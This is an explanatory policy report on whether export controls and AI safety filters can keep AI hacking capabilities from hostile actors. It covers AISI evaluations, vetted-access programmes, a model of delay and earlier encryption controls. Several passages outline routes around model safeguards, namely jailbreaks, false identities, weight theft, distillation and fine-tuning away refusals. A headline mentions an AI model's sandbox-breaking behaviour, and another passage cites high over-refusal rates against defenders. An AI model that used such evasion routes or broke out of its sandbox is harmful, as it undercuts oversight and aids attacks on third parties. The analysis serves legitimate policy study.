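# Can export controls or safety filters keep dangerous AI cyber capabilities from hostile actors?

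## What the two barriers are and whom they are meant to stop

Some AI models can read a program's code, find mistakes its programmers missed, and write a working attack that exploits them. People who maintain software use this ability to fix it, but hostile actors (state services, criminal groups or individuals who attack other people's computer systems) could use it to break in. Governments and AI developers have two main barriers against that. An export control legally requires a company to get a government licence before it gives certain goods, software or technology to foreigners. A safety filter is any measure a developer uses to stop its own model from helping with attacks. Developers usually combine the filter with vetted access, which gives only approved users a less restricted form of the model.

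Whether either barrier works became a practical question in the spring of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the task into 32 steps under 9 milestones, including scouting the network, exploiting a weak machine, stealing credentials and moving on to the next machine. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, was the first to complete the task. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6. A month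 later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, in 3 of 10.

The simulated network was easier than most real ones. It was small and undefended, and the model started with access to it and was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system. But many companies have weak defences, and the models are improving quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete on its own was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend.

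### Flaws, exploits and weights

A software flaw matters for security when it lets someone do something the program should forbid. OpenBSD, an operating system reputed to be very hard to attack, had a flaw for 27 years that let anyone crash a machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found the flaw and that the maintainers have since repaired it.

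An exploit is code or a procedure that uses one or more flaws to gain unauthorised access or control. Mythos Preview chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists yet. Anthropic says it used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw is no longer a zero-day once the maker learns of it, but attackers can still use it until people install the patch.

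A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to the developer's service, so the developer can read the requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer may have trained it to refuse some requests, but a user with modest skill can train it to stop refusing, and no one can recall the downloaded copies.

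### The parts of a safety filter

In refusal training, the developer adjusts the model's weights to train it to decline requests for attacks. The developer can also run classifiers, smaller AI systems outside the model that scan requests and answers and block those they flag as harmful. Staff and software also monitor accounts over time for signs of misuse, and the developer bans users who misuse the service.

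OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports figures that show the first two parts separately. The figures cover requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests. When OpenAI switched off the surrounding safeguards for approved customers, the figure rose only to 2.0%, because the model was still trained to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had retrained to refuse less and to do better at some security tasks, completed 95.0%. These results show how much of the barrier is training, which a person with the weights can undo. They are an in-house measure of how often a model complies, and do not show how well the filter would hold up against someone trying to get past it.

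When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block a request to write an exploit or run a penetration test (a trial attack on a system, normally with its owner's consent), Anthropic answers with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things, so a filter that blocks more attackers will usually block more defenders too. Many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic has since loosened its filter somewhat, and in early testing it counted about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. The company judges the newer safeguards to be just as robust.

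### Vetted access: Glasswing and Daybreak

Developers use vetted access to keep safety filters from blocking defenders. They keep the filter for the public and relax it for people who can prove who they are. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refuses an ordinary customer but writes the exploit for a vetted one. If the vetted customer then asks to try the exploit on a live target, GPT-5.5 refuses. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group subject to stronger checks, builds the attack tool and uses it to break into a test service.

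Anthropic began more restrictively. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, with partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Only these organisations could use Mythos Preview, and they were to use it to find and repair flaws. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities.

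A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, offered to everyone with strong filters as Fable and to vetted users as Mythos. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic manager called the filter on Fable 5 deliberately conservative. The one-week gap raises doubts about how ready the filter was, which only tests of it can settle.

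In October 2026 Anthropic greatly widened vetted access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access, for work such as analysing malicious software, is open to individuals who show government photo ID and, if asked, take a live selfie; the company aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access covers writing exploits and authorised trial attacks, and only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, is limited to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Glasswing's members move into this tier. Anthropic bars extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and by default it keeps records of what users do to look for misuse.

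OpenAI announced its programme, Daybreak, in May 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026). Since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them the special cyber models. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and makes applicants sign legal statements, and since September individual users have needed a hardware security key. The company has favoured broad access from the start, and CyberScoop quotes it as doubting that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups including local governments, community banks and volunteer maintainers.

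Both companies have a reason to give many more users access, since most of the world's software does not belong to 200 organisations. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. But each new user adds an account that somebody can steal or abuse.

| Model | Maker | Date | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | Closed; vetted users only |
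| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | late April 2026 | Closed; public, with filter |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI | 7 May 2026 | Closed; vetted users only |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Closed; public, with filter |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Closed; vetted users only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | mid-2026 | Closed; public, with filter |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI | 10 August 2026 | Closed; vetted users only |
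| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | 5 November 2026 | Closed; vetted users only |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Closed; public, with filter |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Closed; vetted users only |

### Export controls

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, runs the export controls on most civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. BIS publishes a list of controlled items and a list of foreign companies and people who need special scrutiny. Whether an exporter needs a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular transaction or set of transactions, depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. A company that exports without a required licence risks heavy fines, and its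 staff risk prison.

Sharing controlled technology within the United States can count as an export. If a company in California shows such technology to an engineer who is a citizen of another country, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. The rule could matter a good deal to an AI developer, because its research staff may include foreign citizens.

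A filter's decision depends mainly on the request, and vetted access depends on the applicant's identity and work. Export controls apply first by nationality and place, so they do nothing about an American criminal in Ohio but can shut out a hospital in Poland. The developers have many foreign users they want to keep. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO, the European Union's cyber agency, the Ukrainian digital ministry and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. The US government has already applied export controls to models of this kind, issuing a directive in June 2026 to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

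### Three classes of attacker and five routes

State services have skilled staff, large budgets and years to spend on one target. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks. These services can often find zero-days without AI, and a model mostly helps them find more, faster. Organised criminals want a return on their money, so they tend to drop a method once it costs more than the alternatives. Some are highly skilled, and others buy their tools. Anthropic says cybercrime might cost about $500 billion a year, but admits that the figure is hard to estimate. Unskilled individuals have little money and lose interest quickly. A capable model would make the largest difference to them, because it supplies the expertise they lack.

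There are five routes by which any of these could get the capability:

1. They can use the developer's own service under a false identity, with a stolen account or a front company.
2. They can jailbreak the model, which means wording requests so that they get past the filter. A "universal" jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks and a "narrow" one only a few.
3. They can steal the weights, or get access through a leak from a vetted user.
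4. They can copy the model by distillation: they collect its answers in bulk and train a model of their own on them, which picks up part of the ability.
5. They can go to another supplier for a substitute, and if it is an open-weight model they need nobody's permission.

Using a false identity suits a patient attacker. A small testing firm that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access but lacks the usual accreditation must show, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with professional certificates. These requirements will stop a casual attacker, but a state service could set up such a firm and wait the year. Anthropic seems aware of this. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) allows it to reject an applicant because of the risk that capabilities "could be diverted" or that access "could be compelled". The second risk would cover a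 government that orders a company on its territory to hand over its login. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that work mainly for armies, intelligence services or the police.

Filters can partly counter false identities and jailbreaks, and monitoring may catch distillation in progress. Neither works against stolen weights, because the thief runs the model without the classifiers, or against a substitute from another supplier. Anthropic expected in June 2026 that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Much depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which testers have measured.

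### What "prevent" can mean

People who argue over whether these barriers "work" often mean different things by the word. The strictest standard is to keep the capability from all hostile actors permanently, which one stolen copy would make impossible. A weaker standard is to keep it from some of them. A filter that stops every amateur but no state agency would fail the strict standard, yet it might still spare schools and small hospitals many attacks.

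Delaying hostile actors means accepting that they will eventually get the capability but making that happen later. This gives defenders preparation time, in which they can use the capability before hostile actors have it freely, but that time is useful only to the extent that defenders make repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly describe their own barriers as delays. Anthropic wrote at the launch of Glasswing that it would not be long before such capabilities spread, and OpenAI speaks of a narrowing window for defenders. AISI, which sells no models, also expects that capabilities now under control may spread over time.

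The last meaning is to make the capability harder to get. An attacker who has to invent a company, replace banned accounts or find a new jailbreak every month still gets the capability, but spends more money and time and risks discovery. A criminal group may decide that using stolen passwords is easier, while an intelligence service targeting a particular ministry will probably persist.

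## Theory: when a barrier denies a capability and when it only delays it

An attacker who cannot use one model will look for another way to get the same capability. A barrier's effect therefore depends on which routes it leaves open and how soon each would provide the capability. Simple arithmetic shows when a barrier denies the capability and when it only delays it.

### The earliest route decides

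Count time in months from the day a developer first offers a capable closed model. Let T₁ be the month in which a particular attacker could get the capability through the developer's own service ("hosted access"), with a false identity or a jailbreak. Let T₂, T₃ and so on be the months in which other routes would give the same attacker the same capability. The attacker takes whichever comes first, so the capability arrives at the smallest of these numbers. If hosted access is the earliest route and a barrier delays it by d months, then

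gain = min(T₁ + d, earliest other route) − T₁

If some other route was already earlier, the barrier gains nothing.

Suppose an attacker could use a hosted model in month 0, download an open-weight substitute in month 5, develop its own model in month 9, or steal the hosted model's weights in month 12. A filter on the hosted model that fails after three months delays the attacker by three months, but even a permanent filter can't extend the delay beyond five months, because the attacker can then download the substitute.

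The delay from blocking one route depends on which other routes stay open. If someone also stops the open-weight release, the capability arrives in month 9, a further delay of four months. Stopping that release while hosted access stays open adds no delay, and neither does better protection of the weights, since theft was already the slowest route. A safety filter and an export control on the same hosted model both act on hosted access, so together they can still delay the capability by only five months. An export control on chips is different because it can slow the people who build substitutes.

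The answer also changes with the attacker, as these invented cases show:

| Attacker | Arrival with no barrier | Arrival with a perfect barrier on hosted access | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with all four routes | Month 0 | Month 5 | 5 months |
| State service that could develop its own model by month 2 | Month 0 | Month 2 | 2 months |
| State service that already has the capability | Month 0 | Month 0 | None |
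| Individual who can only use the developer's service | Month 0 | Never | No limit |

For the individual in the last row, even a leaky barrier causes the full delay d, and a perfect one effectively denies the capability. But few people stay in that position for long, because once somebody makes an open-weight model available through a website, a person with no skill and no hardware has another way to get the capability.

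Nobody knows in advance when other routes will open, so the expected gain from a barrier is smaller than a planner might guess. Suppose two other routes will each open in either month 2 or month 8, independently and with equal chances. The earlier one opens in month 2 unless both are late, so the average gain is 3.5 months, compared with 5 months if there were only one other route.

The formula also treats the routes as separate, but they can affect each other. If the maker of the open-weight substitute relies on distillation, it needs the original model's outputs, so a barrier on hosted access slows the substitute too. If the substitute slips from month 5 to month 7, the barrier delays the actor by seven months. Chinese developers stay close to American ones partly by distillation, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter controls. A barrier can also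 bring the substitute forward, because customers who lose the American model may pay somebody else to build a replacement.

### Why other routes open with time

Substitutes appear because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money its developer spends on computing for training. The same spending yields better performance over time, because chips do more calculations per dollar and better methods need fewer calculations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

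Reaching a given level of AI performance gets cheaper over time, which lets in developers with less money. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer with a constant budget also gets a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and by the time others reach it, the leaders usually have something better that they can use for defence. Pilz and colleagues think the success of measures against misuse depends on how long a capability takes to spread from the leader that discovers it to malicious actors. If the leader publishes its model's weights, that delay disappears.

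In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the moment, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A government can monitor the frontier by watching a few developers with enormous computing clusters, but to contain a fixed capability it has to watch more and more people as the price of that capability falls. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land. She writes that an AI task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later.

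Hacking ability of a given strength is a fixed capability in this sense, so it becomes harder to contain over time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who gets which capabilities becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls obstruct good uses as well as bad ones. They urge governments to work on adaptation as well, which means reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

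### What defenders can repair in the time gained

The value of a five-month delay depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every h months (the half-life), they have repaired a fraction 1 − 2^(−t/h) of the original flaws after t months.

| Preparation time | Repaired, half-life 3 months | Repaired, half-life 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 69% | 25% |
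| 7 months | 80% | 33% |
| 9 months | 88% | 41% |
| 18 months | 98% | 65% |

The benefit of a barrier depends only on the ratio of the delay, t, to the half-life, h, so repairing twice as fast helps exactly as much as keeping attackers out for twice as long. A government that cannot lengthen the delay may still be able to speed up repairs.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models patch installation with the same kind of curve. It starts from an earlier finding that, for about half of all flaws, half of the affected systems have the patch within about 100 days. At that speed, defenders would patch roughly 65% of systems in five months. This is an average across systems that update at once and others that may never be able to, and attackers can look for the slow ones.

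Lohn and Jackson also found that automated exploit-writing helps attackers more than automated patch-writing helps defenders, and that installing patches faster could matter more than either. One reason is that 78% of patches already exist when a flaw becomes public, so much of the wait is for installation.

A constant half-life probably overstates how quickly defenders will repair flaws if AI floods them with reports. It assumes that people with twice as many flaws to repair will repair twice as many per month, but maintenance teams have limited staff. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes how, when usable reports arrive faster than an organisation can handle them, the backlog grows, staff get worse at choosing what to repair first, and systems stay exposed for longer. To use invented figures again, if 1,000 reports arrive each month and the team can handle 600, the backlog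 grows by 400 flaws a month and reaches 2,000 after five months.

Defenders may also never finish finding flaws. Lohn and Jackson model the rate at which searchers find flaws in a program as C × t^(−α), where t is time, C sets the initial rate and α sets how quickly the rate falls. For simple automated tools that feed a program altered inputs, α is between 2 and 4, and the tools stop finding flaws within months. For people who report flaws for rewards, α is about 0.4, and they keep finding more for years. With their values for this group, the formula gives about 64 flaws in the first 22 weeks and another 33 in the next 22. If AI models search more like creative people than like simple tools, a five-month head start lets defenders remove many flaws but leaves plenty for an attacker who arrives in month 6.

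### The case for denial

Most people who want strict controls do not claim they would work forever, but Toner's main opponents, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, are an exception. As she describes their proposal, they want to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. She replies that chip controls may limit who can build a frontier model but are useless for stopping someone with eight processors in a basement.

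Anthropic's version, in *2028*, concerns the Chinese government and depends on few firms being able to train a leading model. Training takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and American and allied companies make the best ones. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also expects the advantage to compound, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and their models increasingly help to build the next ones. Anthropic thinks the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation.

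Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and would gain from these measures, so its estimate needs independent support. Even if the estimate is correct, a two-year lead is a long delay, not a denial. Nuclear nonproliferation, which supporters of denial often cite as a precedent, took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. It was somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons require fissile material such as enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Chips are a comparable bottleneck for training a large model, but the finished weights are a file that anyone can copy.

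Still, Anthropic mentions that Chinese developers appear to be keeping more of their best models closed, which could bring denial closer for some attackers. If all Chinese developers kept their best models closed, the Chinese state might have a Mythos-class model while criminals elsewhere had none to download.

### The case for buying time

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, argued in *China's own Mythos is coming* (Financial Times, April 2026) that Chinese models were about seven months behind and that tighter controls could stretch this to 18 months or more. He proposed banning all exports to China of AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. He would also block Chinese access to AI chips through rented cloud computers, and Chinese use of American models. He wrote that every extra month lets another bank, hospital or power grid secure itself.

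In the table above, having 18 months instead of 7 raises the share of repaired flaws from 33% to 65% when repair is slow, and from 80% to 98% when it is fast. So McGuire's programme would help most where repair is slow, provided defenders keep repairing flaws through the extra months. It would do little against an attacker who gets past the filter on an American model or steals its weights. McGuire admits that the work has to start again with each new model.

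Toner also accepts delay as a goal, but she mostly emphasizes how the time is used. She calls the period between the first closed model and its freely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer". Developers can lengthen it by holding back open releases, and forecasters can make it start earlier by warning of a capability before it arrives. She suggests using the time to train the staff of power and water companies, build new defensive tools with the best models, and plan for recovery from a large attack. Much of this work doesn't require access to a restricted model.

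She does not promise that the buffer will be enough. Several new threats might arrive at once, or operators of critical systems might be very hard to change. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning.

### The case that controls are futile

The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks something like this has already happened. In Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), he argues that the problem is the general rise in AI capabilities, not any one model. Much of a model's power comes from its harness, the software that gives it tools and steers its work, and writing a better harness doesn't require a data centre. Schneier reports that a company in Prague used a much smaller model with a more sophisticated harness to match the few capabilities of Mythos that outsiders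 could verify. He expects other leading developers to be a few months behind and open models less than a year, so a ban would at best delay the problem briefly.

Others drew the same conclusion that month. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI-driven threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as a sign that the countries no longer believe they can confine the capability to benign users. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that the work will come to resemble fraud prevention, where companies monitor and harden the systems in use.

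This is a strong argument against permanent denial but a much weaker one against delay, because a few months, or most of a year, is what supporters of delay hope to gain. Schneier grants that a delay might be useful, but only if humanity used it to agree on what to do, and he sees no institution that could bring about such an agreement. A software maintainer or a hospital can start patching without global agreement, which Toner counts as an advantage of adaptation.

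His own account of Fable also gives a reason to keep a barrier against amateurs. He writes that Fable stood out because it needed far less expertise and guidance from its user. If so, losing Fable sets unskilled attackers back considerably but has little effect on skilled ones who have a cheap model and a good harness. That difference will shrink as people package good harnesses for others to use.

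### The case that controls backfire

A barrier that stops defenders along with attackers can do harm. Drawing on his experience in the US Department of Defense, Matthew Ferren argues in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that as many defenders as possible should have the tools, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way". He compares this with open-source software and programmes that pay strangers to report flaws, which reveal weaknesses to attackers but, in his judgement, make everyone safer. More than 30 people from industry and universities similarly complained in an open letter that the June order "has taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026).

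Under the repair formula, if defenders with a half-life of three months lose access to the model for two of the five months, they repair 50% of the flaws instead of 69%. If the barrier shuts them out for as long as it shuts out the attackers, they get no preparation time with the model.

Ferren also worries that allies who fear Washington may cut them off without warning have a reason to buy elsewhere. He mentions reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, raised this with other leaders. Cutting off Japan would also hurt American forces, whose bases there depend on Japanese power and water. A customer who leaves also helps fund a rival's development, and the American developer can no longer monitor that customer's use.

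These objections apply most to a barrier that restricts hospitals and hackers alike. Ferren himself supports chip controls against China and action against distillation. His case for broad access, even if it allows some misuse, is harder to accept because it depends on defenders fixing flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Lohn and Jackson's comparison suggests that attackers gain more than defenders from the same automation unless patches also reach users faster.

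### Six conditions for success

For the barriers to work, other routes must open late, hosted access must stay shut to attackers, and defenders must make repairs in the meantime. That gives six conditions:

1. The firms under control are the only ones that hold the capability. If a developer outside their reach already has it, some attackers may have it too.
2. No other supplier releases an equivalent, either as open weights or through a service with weak filters.
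3. Developers and governments can sort users by identity, so that defenders get in and attackers do not.
4. Filters hold against persistent attackers who try many wordings and many accounts.
5. Nobody steals the weights or copies the abilities through distillation.
6. Defenders use the delay to repair flaws, and the repairs reach the systems that people actually run.

Permanent denial would require the first five conditions to hold forever and for every attacker. Even if each independently had an 80% chance of holding for a year, there would be only a 33% chance that all five did. To delay attackers, the conditions need to hold only until defenders have done enough. Whether they hold also depends on the attacker. The first condition fails for a state service that can build its own model, however good the filters are, whereas an amateur may give up at a filter that a professional would get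 past.

The conditions also conflict, because wider access speeds up repairs but adds accounts that attackers can steal. If each account had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, a programme with 200 accounts would have an 18% chance of at least one theft, and one with 10,000 accounts would be almost certain to have one. The damage would then depend on how quickly the developer noticed and closed the account.

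## Historical comparison: earlier controls on encryption and hacking tools

Governments tried to stop digital capabilities from crossing borders long before AI models could write exploits. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption from the early Cold War until about 2000. In 2013, a group of 41 countries agreed to control tools used to break into computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) relied on secrecy to protect its own hacking tools until an unknown group published many of them in 2016 and 2017.

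### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,000 times as many.

After the Second World War, US law classed encryption as a munition. The State Department had to approve each sale and know the final customer, and approval could take weeks or months. According to Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, officials could refuse a sale without considering whether the buyer could get similar equipment elsewhere.

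In 1992 the NSA and the Department of Commerce agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month, so it was too weak to protect a company's product plans. The NSA also had reason to dislike the deal, because its interception equipment had only a fraction of a second to select messages to record, and even weak encryption would interfere with that if enough people used it.

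The export limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions was expensive, and foreign customers would have known that theirs was the weaker one. So companies often sold the weak version to everyone.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records how the government gave way:

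| Date | What US companies could export |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Generally 40-bit encryption, with exceptions such as banks |
| October 1996 | 56-bit encryption, if the maker promised to add a way for authorities to recover keys |
| 1998 | 56-bit encryption without that promise, to most countries |
| January 2000 | Any key length to private users, and retail products to any user, except in seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism |

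### PGP and the foreign substitutes

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies reached the internet and soon spread abroad. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation.

Meanwhile MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book. The typeface made it easy to scan the code back into a working file. The government didn't challenge the book, but it still claimed the right to control the same code in electronic form. It refused to let another programmer, Philip Karn, export a diskette of encryption code that he was free to export on paper.

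Foreign companies were writing their own encryption too. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and took half of the European internet banking market. Ferren fears that controls on AI could backfire in the same way, by giving foreign competitors their first customers.

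A group campaigning against the controls helped pay for that survey, and it counted products rather than users. Hoffman and colleagues also describe a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which were not neutral either. It found that American software still dominated the world market and that some foreign products might be less secure than their labels claimed. Both findings can be true, because a foreign bank or army that wanted strong encryption could buy it, while most people used whatever came with their American software.

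### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program without asking for a licence. In 1995 he sued the government, arguing that its rules violated his First Amendment right to free speech. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* summarizes the eight-year case. In April 1996 a federal judge held that source code counts as speech. She later found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they made people get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one, objecting that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, with no firm deadline and no court review.

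*Bernstein* left open whether the government can control the export of code, although people often cite it as having settled that the government can't. The appeals court withdrew its opinion in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein lost in 2003 because the judge found he no longer had standing to sue. Other courts disagreed with one another. A judge in Washington rejected Karn's free-speech claim, while an appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that source code is protected speech but that national security might still outweigh the protection.

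The disagreement over Bernstein's program was largely about whether code expresses ideas or simply makes a machine do something. The free speech argument seems weaker for model weights, because a mathematician can read Bernstein's program to learn a method, and nobody reads billions of numbers that way.

### What forty years of control achieved, and what it cost

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, yet they write that the policy "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years in preventing the widespread use of encryption. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign also opposed the controls, and its *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption. Forty years is much longer than the delays typically discussed in the AI debate.

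For most of the time that governments controlled encryption exports, nearly all the buyers were governments, and few companies made the equipment. The policy collapsed within a decade once the internet gave ordinary businesses a need for encryption and let programmers in many countries work on it together. The US military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security, which the export rules discouraged companies from making. Then European governments, alarmed by reports of American spying, loosened their own controls. Models that can hack already have many civilian users, so a developer or government that restricts them should expect similar pressure to loosen controls from the start.

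In 2015, many programs still supported the weak export encryption, even though the rules that produced it had ended. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on which kind of encryption to use. In an attack that researchers named FREAK, someone positioned between them altered the browser's opening message to ask for export encryption. Some browsers accepted the weak key that came back although they hadn't asked for one, as the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains. The attacker could then work out the key and read the traffic.

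More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable to FREAK, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). The NSA's website was among them. A few months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing keys. So fifteen years after Washington had largely given up its export controls on encryption, attackers could still use the weak encryption they left behind against people who had modern encryption.

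### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on a common list of weapons and sensitive technology, which each member controls under its own law. In 2013 the members added systems for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software", and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. The term roughly means software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions.

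*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft US rule published in the Federal Register in May 2015, would have required an export licence for every destination except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for anything that had or supported zero-day exploits. They expected to treat American companies' foreign subsidiaries and some close allies more favourably, but those users would still have needed licences.

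Security researchers objected strongly. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the government that many of his students were foreign citizens, so explaining an unpublished flaw to them could count as a deemed export. He listed defensive tools that the draft rule appeared to cover, including the isolated environments in which antivirus companies run malicious software to study it. The draft could also have covered programs that recover files from ransomware, because they exploit flaws in the ransomware. Defenders need automation to protect whole organisations, so Bratus thought the rule would help attackers by restricting it.

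The government had answered that researchers could still send each other exploits, because the draft did not control them. Bratus replied that researchers also need to explain how an exploit works and how to produce others like it. EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that researchers prove a flaw is real with the same tools that sellers use to make zero-days for the market. The draft had no good way to tell defenders from attackers, which is the third of the six conditions.

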